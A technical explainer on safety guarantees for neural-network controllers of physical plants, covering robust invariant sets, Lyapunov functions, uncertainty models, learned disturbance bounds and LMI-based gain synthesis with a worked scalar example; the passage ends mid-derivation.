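# Safety guarantees for neural-network controllers from robust state-feedback design under bounded disturbances

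## What does a safety guarantee for a neural-network controller say?

A neural-network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It receives measurements, such as a temperature, a speed or a voltage, and computes the command sent to a heater, a motor or a power converter, often many times a second. Ordinary training does not ensure that the system stays within its limits. Robust control, a branch of control engineering several decades old, provides this guarantee for simpler controllers. The designer assumes that disturbances and model errors stay below known bounds, and proves that a control law keeps the system within its limits for all disturbances and errors within those bounds.

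People combine robust control with deep reinforcement learning in the hope of getting the provable guarantees of the first and the performance of the second. According to *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020), robust control tends to produce simple, often linear, controllers that perform poorly in the average case. Deep reinforcement learning adjusts a network by trial and error to collect more reward, and the resulting networks perform well on many tasks but lack guarantees.

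### Plant, state, input and feedback

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state x is a list of numbers describing its current condition, such as the position and speed of a cart. The input u is the quantity the controller sets. The disturbance w represents influences outside the controller's control, such as gusts and changing loads. In most robust designs, it also includes the gap between the model and the real machine. Time advances in steps, and the plant follows a rule x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where x⁺ is the state one step later.

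A controller closes the loop with a rule u = π(x), which control engineers call a feedback law and machine-learning researchers call a policy. If π uses the measured state itself, this is state feedback. A trained network with fixed weights is also a function π, more complicated than a linear rule, but the same questions apply to it. They are hard to answer because the network's output changes the state, and the new state is the network's next input, so an error at one step affects every later step.

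A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the ideas:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1.

Here x could be the deviation of a temperature from its target, in scaled units. Without control, the plant is unstable because any deviation grows by a fifth at each step. Starting from 0.5 with no disturbance, the state goes to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037, so it exceeds its limit at the fourth step. The controller u = −0.7x changes the rule to x⁺ = 0.5x + w, which halves the deviation at each step before adding the disturbance.

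### Why good averages are not enough

Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, which is an average over many runs, but a limit on a machine is a different kind of requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a constraint violation may be rare but catastrophic, and that a smooth penalty in the reward may be unable to represent it.

The usual repair is to count violations as a cost and require the expected cost of a run to stay below a budget, but this still constrains only an average. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets a budget of 25 even though one run in ten reaches four times that budget. They also ran five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the average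 cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, but on one task an algorithm named CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, and a worst-tenth cost of 139. Even a policy that met the budget in every run could still commit violations, so it would not be safe in the sense used here, which permits none.

A bound on expected cost does not limit the cost of every run, even if the bound holds with high probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves such a bound with high probability over the randomness of learning, but individual runs may still exceed it.

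Another, simpler problem is that training tests a network mostly in the states a good controller reaches. In the scalar example, the loop under u = −0.7x settles within 0.2 of zero, as the calculation below shows. Suppose a network agrees with −0.7x near zero but outputs 0 when x = 0.9. Runs that start near zero will rarely reach that state, so the fault has almost no effect on training. If the plant restarts at 0.9 after a power cut, the next state is 1.08 even with no disturbance.

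Donti and colleagues saw related failures in simulations of systems including a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor and a small power grid. Networks trained purely by reinforcement learning often became unstable under disturbances, both during and after training. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues' overview of the field, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), lists the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

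### The form of the guarantee

A safety guarantee drops the average and covers every case in a stated class. Write X for the states within the limits, U for the allowed inputs, W for the disturbance set and S for the set of permitted starting states. The guarantee then reads:

For every start x(0) in S, and for every sequence w(0), w(1), w(2), … with each value in W, the loop x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)) keeps x(k) in X and π(x(k)) in U at every step k = 0, 1, 2, …

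The designer fixes π first, and the guarantee must then hold for every sequence of disturbances in W, including one that always pushes the system toward the nearest limit. The disturbances need not be random or independent of one another. The guarantee applies at every future step, however long the system runs. It does not cover an initial state outside S or a disturbance outside W, so its practical value depends on how well the engineer has chosen W from data and physical knowledge.

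Published guarantees have this form, with some variations. In *Robust Output Regulation with Ellipsoidal State and Input Constraints*, Gül and Sarsılmaz (2026) look for a controller that keeps the state and input within their limits at all times, for every initial state in X and every external signal in a known set. They also allow errors in the plant's matrices, but require only that the result hold in some neighborhood of zero error. The designer therefore knows the bound on the external signals in advance, whereas the model errors are covered up to some positive size that the problem statement doesn't specify.

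Gül and Sarsılmaz list a second, separate requirement that the tracking error, the difference between the plant's output and its target, tend to zero. This convergence requirement is independent of the limits. An oven controller that settles at 200 °C after passing through 260 °C may be stable and still break a limit of 250 °C. Another that lets the temperature wander between 150 °C and 240 °C forever stays within the limit but never settles. Constraint satisfaction applies to every state along the way, while stability is about long-run behaviour. Papers sometimes prove only one of these under the heading of "safety" or "robustness", so a reader has to check which one was proved.

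A guarantee can also be deterministic or probabilistic. The review *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) contrasts a robust guarantee, under which every possible run meets the specification, with a probabilistic one, under which a run meets it with probability at least 1 − ε. A probabilistic guarantee can be much easier to obtain, and it may be the only one available if disturbances have no firm bound. But even if each run fails independently with a probability of only 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand runs is about 63%.

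Probabilistic guarantees also differ among themselves in what the probability refers to:

- Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, check a trained network with conformal prediction, a method that turns a sample of test results into a statistical bound on future ones.
- *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds only the long-run rate at which a learned component misjudges its own uncertainty, and accordingly describes the guarantee as soft rather than hard.
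- Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, obtain a result that holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The disturbances are still bounded, and the exception is a set of states so thin that continuous random noise has zero probability of landing on it.

The last of these is close to a deterministic guarantee in practice, and the second is a long way from one.

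### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

A safety guarantee covers infinitely many disturbance sequences over an infinite time horizon, so simulation cannot prove it. A proof needs a certificate, a mathematical object that reduces the claim to a finite check.

The usual certificate that limits hold is a robust invariant set, a set of states that the loop, once inside, never leaves under any disturbance from W. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, write the condition as F(S) ⊆ S ⊆ X, where F(S) contains every state that the loop can reach in one step from S. The condition checks only one step, but by induction it keeps the loop in S at every later step. Since S lies within X, the state limits always hold. The input limits need a separate check that π(x) lies in U for every x in S.

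S generally cannot be all of X, the set of states within the limits, because, as Schoellig and colleagues note, some states satisfy the limits now but lead unavoidably to a violation later. The scalar plant has such states if its actuator is weakened to |u| ≤ 0.2. From a positive state, the strongest correction is then u = −0.2, and against a disturbance of 0.1 the next state is 1.2x − 0.1, which exceeds x whenever x is above 0.5. A plant that starts at 0.6 is within its limit of 1, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 will drive it past that limit whatever the controller does. With the weaker actuator, no invariant interval around zero can be wider than [−0.5, 0.5].

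With the original actuator and u = −0.7x, the whole interval [−1, 1] works. If |x| ≤ 1, then

|x⁺| = |0.5x + w| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6,

which is inside the interval, and the input satisfies |u| = 0.7|x| ≤ 0.7. Both limits therefore hold for ever from every start in [−1, 1]. That is a complete safety guarantee in two lines of arithmetic.

The same loop also settles. Applying the rule k times gives

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 0.1(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 0.1/(1 − 0.5).

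The first term decays to zero and the second is 0.2. From x(0) = 1 with the disturbance held at 0.1, the state takes the values 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and continues to decrease toward 0.2. The bound cannot be improved, because at x = 0.2 the constant disturbance cancels the contraction: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

For stability the standard certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which works like stored energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along the path of the system. For the scalar loop V(x) = x² will do. Without disturbance, one step takes x² to 0.25x². With disturbance V cannot fall at every step, since a push at x = 0 must raise it. What one can show is

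V(x⁺) − V(x) = (0.5x + w)² − x² ≤ −0.5x² + 2w²,

where the inequality uses xw ≤ 0.25x² + w². The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| > 2|w|, so under the worst disturbance V falls as long as the state is more than 0.2 from zero. This is the band found above, by a different argument.

This behavior is called input-to-state stability. The effect of the initial state fades, and the remaining deviation has a bound that shrinks to zero with the disturbance. In the definition that Schoellig and colleagues use, the distance from the target obeys |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w| so far), where β tends to zero as k grows and γ increases from zero with the size of the disturbance. The scalar loop has β(r, k) = 0.5ᵏr and γ(r) = 2r. The definition includes no limits on state or input, so an input-to-state stable loop can still violate the plant's limits, for example if γ is so large that the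 bound allows deviations beyond the machine's physical range.

### Ellipsoids, polytopes and matrix inequalities

In one dimension, a safe set is an interval. With more state variables, the designer must choose a shape, commonly an ellipsoid or a polytope. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, the set of x with xᵀΓx ≤ 1, where Γ is a positive definite matrix (one for which xᵀΓx is positive for every nonzero x). A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, such as a box, formed by intersecting finitely many half-spaces.

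Separate limits on temperature and pressure form a box, which a polytope can match exactly. An ellipsoid inside the box leaves out the corners, but it takes only one matrix to describe, however many limits there are. Ellipsoids also work well with Lyapunov functions, because if V(x) = xᵀPx, every set of the form V(x) ≤ c is an ellipsoid. If V decreases everywhere on the boundary of such a set under every disturbance, the state cannot leave the set.

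Ellipsoids are also popular because they can be computed efficiently using linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). An LMI requires an affine combination of symmetric matrices to be positive semidefinite (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, 1993). Affine means that the unknowns enter only as a weighted sum plus a constant, and positive semidefinite is the matrix version of "not negative". For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and an unknown y in the other two places is positive semidefinite exactly when −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. The solutions of an LMI always form a convex set, one without dents or holes, and numerical solvers handle such problems efficiently. Before the controller runs, Gül and Sarsılmaz use one LMI to find feedback gains that make an ellipsoid robustly invariant, and another to keep the input within its limits.

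### Two meanings of "slack variable"

The literature on these designs uses the term "slack variable" for two unrelated things, and mixing them up leads to a serious misreading.

A slack matrix is an extra unknown in an LMI that separates the feedback gain from the Lyapunov matrix, which would otherwise be multiplied together. It does not measure how far a limit is exceeded. The idea is usually associated with de Oliveira, Bernussou and Geromel (1999), whose *A new discrete-time robust stability conditions* gives a stability test for uncertain systems with "a kind of decoupling" between the Lyapunov matrix and the system matrices. Their test gives better results than the classical one, which uses a single Lyapunov function for all cases. The name appears in *Memory Resilient Gain-scheduled State-Feedback Control of Uncertain LTI/LPV Systems with Time-Varying Delays* (2012), where a "slack"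 matrix removes products of unknowns from the design conditions. In *LMI relaxations and its application to data-driven control design*, Seuret et al. (2023) treat slack variables as additional degrees of freedom, unnecessary in general but useful when the system matrices are uncertain. In *Covariance Stabilization for a class of Stochastic Discrete-time Linear Systems*, Moussa and Peaucelle (2025) compute the gain as K = TS⁻¹, where S is the slack matrix and T is another unknown, and use a separate Lyapunov matrix for each extreme case of the uncertain plant.

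A constraint slack is a non-negative number ε that loosens a limit. In the scalar example, |x| ≤ 1 would become |x| ≤ 1 + ε, so ε = 0.05 would let the state reach 1.05. Schoellig and colleagues present slack as a way to keep an optimization solvable when no input can satisfy the strict limits, with a penalty that discourages large ε.

A slack matrix can make a proof possible for more plants without changing the limits, whereas a positive constraint slack allows the controller to violate them. If a paper reports that "slack variables improved feasibility", that could mean either a stronger proof or a weaker requirement.

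### Three routes to a guarantee

The scalar controller was easy to certify because it was linear. A network is harder to certify because its response can bend in thousands of places. There are broadly three ways to guarantee its safety, and the earlier faulty network, which outputs 0 at x = 0.9, shows how they differ.

One way to guarantee a neural-network controller's safety is to filter its actions. The engineer first designs a robust controller with its certificate. The network then proposes inputs, and the filter replaces any that would invalidate the certificate. At x = 0.9, a filter based on the interval [−1, 1] would change a proposed input of 0 to −0.18, the nearest input that keeps the next state in that interval for every allowed disturbance. Donti and colleagues build this correction into the network as its last layer, so it also applies during training. Their certificate is a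 Lyapunov function, and the correction moves the network's output to the nearest input that makes the function decrease fast enough under the worst disturbance.

Another approach is to have the network imitate a robust controller and to bound the approximation error, which is the difference between their outputs. Alsmeier and colleagues do this for model predictive control, which plans a sequence of inputs at every step by solving an optimization problem and therefore takes a lot of computation. They treat the network's error as one more bounded disturbance and design the original controller to withstand it. In the scalar example, a network that stays within 0.3 of −0.7x everywhere on [−1, 1] keeps the next state within 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the input within 1, so both limits are satisfied. The faulty network is off by 0.63 at x = 0.9, which exceeds the 0.3 bound. It is difficult to prove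 that the bound holds everywhere rather than only at the training points.

The remaining route is to train the network by any method, then verify the closed loop by searching for an invariant set or a Lyapunov function. No such search could certify the faulty network on [−1, 1], because the state leaves that interval when it starts from 0.9. But a search may also fail for a safe network, because the bounds used on the network's behavior may be too coarse. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, observe that methods for verifying a given network do not necessarily help in designing one. They instead impose the certificate during training as a hard constraint on the network's weights, and improve the reward subject to that constraint.

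## Which disturbances and model errors does the guarantee cover?

Every robust guarantee for a network starts from a disturbance set W. In the scalar example, W was the interval |w| ≤ 0.1 and the plant's coefficient was exactly 1.2. In real systems, the effect of some uncertainties depends on the state. A gust pushes a drone whatever the drone is doing, but an error in a cart's friction coefficient has no effect while the cart stands still. The guarantee an engineer can prove depends on how the model represents this difference.

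### Additive, polytopic and norm-bounded uncertainty

The simplest description adds the disturbance to a linear model:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with w in W.

The matrices A and B determine how the current state and input affect the next state. For a car following another car, the state consists of the gap and the relative speed, and w includes the leader's acceleration. The leader's engine and brakes limit w, but within those limits w can take any value, regardless of what the follower does.

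Other errors multiply the state or the input. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, give mass and friction as examples, and note that robust MPC algorithms typically handle only additive uncertainty. A polytopic model represents multiplicative errors directly:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with (A, B) in the convex hull of (A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L).

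The convex hull contains every weighted average of the listed pairs, which are its vertices. Suppose a cart loses between 5% and 15% of its speed to friction at each step, and one unit of motor command adds between 0.8 and 1.2 units of speed, depending on the load. The four combinations of these extreme values are the vertices. The true model can lie anywhere between them and can change from one step to the next.

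The hull contains infinitely many models, but for a given state and input it is enough to check the vertices. The next state under any model in the hull is a weighted average of the next states under the vertex models, so a convex set that contains all the vertex models' next states also contains that average. Dawson and colleagues use the same property to check their certificate for a range of masses or friction values, which requires the dynamics to be affine in the uncertain parameters.

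A third description limits the size of the error by a quantity that depends on the state and input:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, G determines which states the error affects, and C and D determine how large the error may be. Donti and colleagues use the continuous-time version for a pole balanced on a cart. Their linear model is exact when the pole is upright and at rest with no force on the cart, and its error can grow as the pole tilts and the force increases.

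A polytopic model can be more precise than a norm bound, but it can become very large. If n matrix entries vary independently, the model has 2ⁿ vertices, so 20 uncertain entries give about a million. A norm bound replaces all the vertices with one inequality. Donti and colleagues describe a way to convert vertices into a norm bound, but warn that the result may be loose.

### Errors that vanish at the target and errors that persist

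At x = 0 and u = 0, the polytopic model gives x⁺ = 0 and the norm bound forces w to be zero. In both cases the plant can stay exactly at its target, so it may be possible to prove that it converges there. With an additive disturbance, one can prove at most that the state settles into a small set around the target, as in the scalar example.

The running example can include both kinds of error if its coefficient is also uncertain:

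x⁺ = ax + u + w, with 1.1 ≤ a ≤ 1.3 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

Under u = −0.7x, the closed-loop coefficient a − 0.7 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the next state is 0.6x + w in the worst case. From any start in [−1, 1], the next state is within 0.7 of zero, and both limits still hold. The residual radius, the distance from zero within which the state eventually settles, grows from 0.2 to 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. If w = 0, the state converges to zero for every a in the range, even if a changes at each step.

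An engineer could instead treat the coefficient error as an additive disturbance. On [−1, 1] the term (a − 1.2)x is at most 0.1 in size, so the total disturbance is at most 0.2, and the loop 0.5x + w has a residual radius of 0.4. This is too pessimistic because once |x| ≤ 0.4, the coefficient error contributes at most 0.04. Repeating the calculation on each smaller interval gives radii of 0.28, then 0.256, approaching 0.25. The additive description is valid throughout, but on its own it does not account for the error shrinking with the state.

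For persistent disturbances, Donti and colleagues use a guarantee from H∞ control, a branch of robust control that limits how strongly disturbances are amplified. It requires

∫ cost dt ≤ γ² ∫ ‖w‖² dt + V(x(0))/σ,

where the cost is a quadratic function of state and input, V is the Lyapunov function, and γ and σ are positive constants. The inequality is informative if the total energy of the disturbance, ∫‖w‖² dt, is finite. A steady crosswind that never stops has infinite energy, so the right-hand side is infinite. Even with finite energy, the inequality limits an accumulated cost and contains no explicit limit on position or temperature at any moment.

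A parameter error may also shift the plant's equilibrium. In Donti and colleagues' quadrotor model, a baseline thrust exactly cancels the assumed weight. If the true mass is 10% higher, the drone accelerates downward at about 0.9 m/s² even at x = 0 and u = 0. Part of the mass error's effect therefore remains at the origin and belongs in W. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (Talukder and Kumar, 2021) excludes this case by assuming that the equilibrium is the same for all parameter values. Its proof of convergence to the origin depends on that assumption, which the paper calls standard in the literature.

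### Turning nonlinearity into a bounded error

Linear designs can cover nonlinear plants if the engineer treats the nonlinearity as a disturbance. One approximates the true rule f by a linear one near an operating point and defines the remainder

r(x, u) = f(x, u) − Ax − Bu,

with the operating point at zero. For a smooth f, the remainder grows roughly with the square of the distance from zero. It has no useful bound over all states, but it does have one on any limited region.

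Suppose the scalar plant with a = 1.2 also has a quadratic term:

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5x² + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Under u = −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x + 0.5x² + w. On the region |x| ≤ ρ, the remainder 0.5x² is at most 0.5ρ², so the next state is at most 0.5ρ + 0.5ρ² + 0.1 in size. The state stays in the region if this bound is at most ρ. For ρ = 0.6 the bound is 0.58, so the proof succeeds. It fails for ρ = 1, where the bound is 1.1, because the remainder is too large. It also fails for ρ = 0.2, where the bound is 0.22, because the region is too small to absorb the disturbance. The proof works for values of ρ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

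The bound of 0.18 on the remainder holds only while |x| ≤ 0.6, and the proof that |x| stays within this limit uses that bound. The proof avoids circularity by induction. The region |x| ≤ 0.6 is a robust invariant set for the plant with the remainder included, so if the state starts there, the bound holds and the next state is also in the region, where the bound holds again. If the region contained no invariant set, a bound computed on it would prove nothing about later steps.

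Some papers assume the invariant set exists instead of constructing it. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) assumes that a set Z accounts for both the linearization mismatch and the disturbance, and then applies the standard proof for linear plants. Such a set follows from the stability of the loop if the plant is linear, but the engineer still has to find one for a nonlinear plant, which may be the hardest part of the work.

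Talukder and Kumar find the region by starting with one that contains only the origin, where the linear model is exact, and enlarging it in small increments. At each size they bound how fast the nonlinear terms can change over all states in the region, all allowed parameters and all inputs the network might produce. They then test whether an LMI still has a solution. When it no longer does, they return to the last region that worked and choose an ellipsoid inside it as the certified set of starting states.

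Donti and colleagues assume that the initial states lie inside a level set of the Lyapunov function V, which in turn lies inside the box where the linearization bound holds. Since V decreases, the state cannot leave the level set or the box. This argument is valid, but the box and the bound are approximate. They chose the box to contain every state that an ordinary linear controller reached from 50 starting points. They then fitted C and D on a grid with 50 values per variable, which leaves the error between grid points unchecked. The cart-pole bound also assumes a force of at most 10 units, but their set of safe inputs does not itself enforce this limit. Talukder and Kumar propose a more rigorous method for their own bounds, using a solver that can establish an inequality over a whole region to a chosen accuracy.

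Regions fixed in advance can be needlessly large for a plant that follows a planned path. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, compute the remainder only in a tube, a band around the planned trajectory that contains every possible disturbed trajectory. The same circularity appears here, since a wider tube increases the remainder, which in turn widens the tube. They include both in one optimization problem and prove that any solution satisfying all its constraints gives a tube that contains every true trajectory until the end of the plan.

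In experiments by Fang and colleagues, including the remainder widened the tubes by only 4% for a simulated satellite with seven state variables. These tubes were about 20% narrower than those of an earlier method that used one curvature bound for the whole operating range. For a neural-network model of an arm pushing a T-shaped object, including the remainder widened the tubes by 99%. All simulated trajectories stayed in these wider tubes, but some left the narrower ones computed without the remainder. This guarantee applies only to the learned model, because they do not bound the difference between that model and the real object.

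A controller that plans repeatedly must also preserve the bound from one plan to the next. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) includes a limit on the linearization error as a constraint in every plan. Its proof of recursive feasibility (if the planning problem is solvable now, it remains solvable at every later step) shows that the next plan can meet this limit too.

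### Where the bounds come from

Some bounds come from physical limits, such as the maximum deceleration brakes can produce or the limit that supply voltage puts on a heater's power. These bounds hold wherever the physical argument applies, but they are often wide. Other bounds have no physical basis. In Donti and colleagues' microgrid experiment, w is the gap between power demand and solar output, and they drew the matrix C, which bounds w, at random from a normal distribution. A random C is adequate for comparing algorithms, but the resulting guarantee does not describe any particular grid.

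Set-membership identification uses measurements to narrow parameter bounds. It assumes a hard limit on w and discards every parameter value that could not have produced the data. In the running example, suppose the engineer measures x = 0.8, applies u = −0.56 and then measures x⁺ = 0.34. The plant equation gives 0.8a = 0.90 − w. Since |w| ≤ 0.1, a must lie between 1.0 and 1.25. Together with the earlier range, this leaves 1.1 ≤ a ≤ 1.25, and the residual radius under u = −0.7x falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

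The new range is only as reliable as the bound on w. If the true disturbance had been −0.14, a plant with a = 1.3 would have produced the same measurement, and the engineer would have discarded the correct value of a. Measurements taken near the target also provide little information about a, because at x = 0.1 the uncertainty in w alone leaves a range of width 2. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) describes a controller that can repeat this kind of update online and recompute its disturbance bounds from the current set of possible parameters and the planned trajectory.

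### Learning a disturbance set from samples

Data can also shrink W itself, but the guarantee then becomes statistical. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) start from a polytope W that contains all possible disturbances but is larger than necessary. They assume that A and B are known exactly and that the controller measures the full state without error, so each past disturbance can be computed as w = x⁺ − Ax − Bu. They also assume that disturbances are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution.

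Before operation begins, an optimization computes a small disturbance set that contains every recorded sample. It does this by moving each face of W inward by a separate amount, and it may also shift the whole set. After each step of operation, the controller computes a small set of the same form that contains both the previous set and the newest disturbance, so the set can only grow, but it never extends beyond W. The controller plans against this learned set, using a tube that can change in size but not in shape.

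The number of samples determines the strength of the guarantee. With n_x state variables and a W described by n_v inequalities, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ))

samples, where e ≈ 2.718. Then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance falls outside the learned set with probability at most ε. The confidence level allows for an unrepresentative sample, and ε allows for an unusual disturbance later.

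Gao and colleagues test the method in a simulation of the car-following problem. At 95% confidence, 100 samples give ε = 0.174, 1,000 give 0.0174 and 10,000 give 0.0017. A controller that plans against the full W finds no solution from either of the two test states, whereas the learning controller finds one from both. The learning controller takes 0.24 seconds per step on average, compared with 0.03 for the conventional controller. They use only 30 samples for the figures showing the learned set and the larger operating region. Their formula then gives an ε of about 0.58, so the theorem allows more than half of all future disturbances to fall outside the set.

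Recursive feasibility also becomes probabilistic. If the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, again with confidence 1 − δ. The guaranteed probability of remaining feasible for 100 steps is about 84% with 10,000 samples and 17% with 1,000. In simulation, all 100 runs at each of the three sample sizes remained feasible throughout, although 100 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 2% or 3%. Increasing the sample size from 100 to 10,000 also lowered the highest relative speed from which the controller could start at one relative position, from 6.68 to 6.45, because the larger sample contained more extreme disturbances.

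The assumption of independent draws is the weakest point in this example. A leading car that brakes usually keeps braking for several steps. Gao and colleagues also include modeling error in w, but modeling error depends on the state, so it tends to recur when the plant returns to the same state. Samples from calm traffic would also provide little information about an emergency stop.

### Too small or too large a set

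For the scalar plant with the weaker actuator, |u| ≤ 0.2, covering larger disturbances leaves a smaller range of safe starting states. With a = 1.2 and a disturbance bound d, the largest invariant interval is [−(1 − 5d), 1 − 5d] if d is at most 1/6. For d = 0.05 the plant can start anywhere within 0.75 of zero. For d = 0.1 this falls to the 0.5 found earlier, and for d = 0.15 to 0.25. Above 1/6 there is no invariant interval, so no controller can guarantee that the limits hold from any starting state.

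An engineer who wants a wide operating range therefore has a reason to choose a small d. Suppose the engineer sets d to 0.05, but the true disturbance stays at 0.1. A start at 0.7 is then certified as safe. Yet even with the strongest correction, the state rises to 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.91 and 1.00, and passes its limit at the sixth step. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this plant because the disturbance is larger than the assumed bound.

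A designer can sometimes avoid the trade, because a large W may reflect a crude description rather than a large disturbance. Representing the coefficient error as a multiple of x reduced the residual radius from 0.4 to 0.25 without excluding any plant. Local bounds can also help. On a simulated planar quadrotor, Fang and colleagues obtained tubes with 91% less area than a method that certifies the entire state space, and the drone could take a more direct route between obstacles. When the description is already tight, the remaining options are a stronger actuator, wider limits or a weaker guarantee.

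### Worst-case or probabilistic bounds

The main argument for worst-case bounds is that they require no assumptions about how disturbances are distributed or how they depend on each other and on the state. This is important under feedback because linearization error and the approximation error of a network that imitates another controller both depend on the state. A worst-case bound covers both errors even though neither behaves like independent noise.

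However, the worst case may be so rare that protecting against it wastes most of the plant's capacity. In the loop 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the state approaches the residual radius of 0.2 only if the disturbance stays near its maximum for several consecutive steps. If w were independent and uniformly distributed on the same interval, the standard deviation of x would be 0.067. Some disturbances, such as wind, also have no obvious maximum, so any finite W excludes some possible events. By giving a probability, the designer at least states how often they expect those events to happen.

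Distributionally robust control is a compromise that assumes the distribution of w is uncertain but close to a nominal one, and optimizes against the worst distribution in that neighborhood. Gramlich, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems*, measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to match the other. They show that one can compute the controller by solving an LMI when the nominal distribution is normal and the plant's matrices are known.

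The scalar loop shows why independent and correlated disturbances are treated separately. Suppose w has a nominal standard deviation of 0.04 and its true distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 of the nominal one, so that its root-mean-square size is at most 0.05. If disturbances at different steps are independent with zero mean, the long-run root-mean-square deviation of x is at most 0.058. If they may be correlated, it can reach 0.1, because a disturbance can keep pushing in one direction. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence would underestimate the worst-case deviation by more than 40%.

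This approach protects against errors in the assumed distribution, but Gramlich and colleagues bound only the long-run average of an expected squared output. Their set of distributions includes the normal distribution, and independent normal disturbances will eventually push the state past any fixed limit. The method therefore suits goals such as energy use or tracking accuracy, where an occasional bad step does little harm. Guaranteeing that a temperature or voltage never exceeds its limit still requires a hard bound on the disturbance w.

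## How is a robust feedback gain computed, and what do slack matrices add?

The gain in u = −0.7x was a guess that happened to work. Guessing rarely works with several states and inputs, because a gain that damps one state can excite another, and each guess still needs an invariant set to prove it safe. The usual method finds the gain and the set together by solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI). The result can then serve as a fallback controller and a certificate for a neural network. The size of the certified set matters because the set determines where the network may operate.

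### From invariance to a matrix inequality

Write the plant as

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew, with wᵀw ≤ 1.

The matrix E now carries the size of the disturbance, so the running example has E = 0.1 and |w| ≤ 1 instead of |w| ≤ 0.1. Under u = Kx the loop is x⁺ = Fx + Ew, where F = A + BK. The unknowns are the gain K and a positive definite matrix P that describes the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. This ellipsoid is robustly invariant if

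xᵀPx ≤ 1 and wᵀw ≤ 1 together imply (Fx + Ew)ᵀP(Fx + Ew) ≤ 1.

The implication covers infinitely many pairs of x and w. The S-procedure replaces it with a single inequality. One looks for non-negative weights α and β, with α + β ≤ 1, such that

(Fx + Ew)ᵀP(Fx + Ew) ≤ α xᵀPx + β wᵀw for all x and w.

If such weights exist, the implication holds because when xᵀPx and wᵀw are both at most 1, the right-hand side is at most α + β, which is at most 1. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2025), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, state the rule for any number of quadratic conditions. The converse fails in general, since a set can be invariant even when no suitable weights exist. Making α + β less than 1 has no benefit, so one sets β = 1 − α.

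In the running example F = 0.5 and E = 0.1. Take the interval |x| ≤ 0.2, which means P = 25, and α = 0.5. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is then

12.5x² + 0.5w² − 25(0.5x + 0.1w)² = (2.5x − 0.5w)²,

which is never negative, so the interval is invariant.

For a computer to find K and P, the inequality has to become an LMI. At present it is not one, because K sits inside F and the left-hand side multiplies it by P and by itself. The Schur complement removes these products. It is a rule for block matrices: if R is positive definite, then M − NᵀR⁻¹N is positive semidefinite exactly when the larger matrix with M and R on its diagonal, and Nᵀ and N in the corners, is positive semidefinite. Using it with R = P⁻¹ moves F and E to the border of a larger matrix, where they appear only once. The designer then defines Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, and multiplies the first block row and the first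 block column by Q, which does not change whether the matrix is positive semidefinite. The result is

```
[ αQ         0          (AQ + BY)ᵀ ]
[ 0          (1 − α)I   Eᵀ         ]   ⪰ 0
[ AQ + BY    E          Q          ]
```

where I is the identity matrix and ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. For a fixed α, every entry is affine in the unknowns Q and Y, so this is an LMI. A solver returns Q and Y, and the gain is K = YQ⁻¹.

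A second use of the Schur complement gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

Q ⪰ FQFᵀ/α + EEᵀ/(1 − α).

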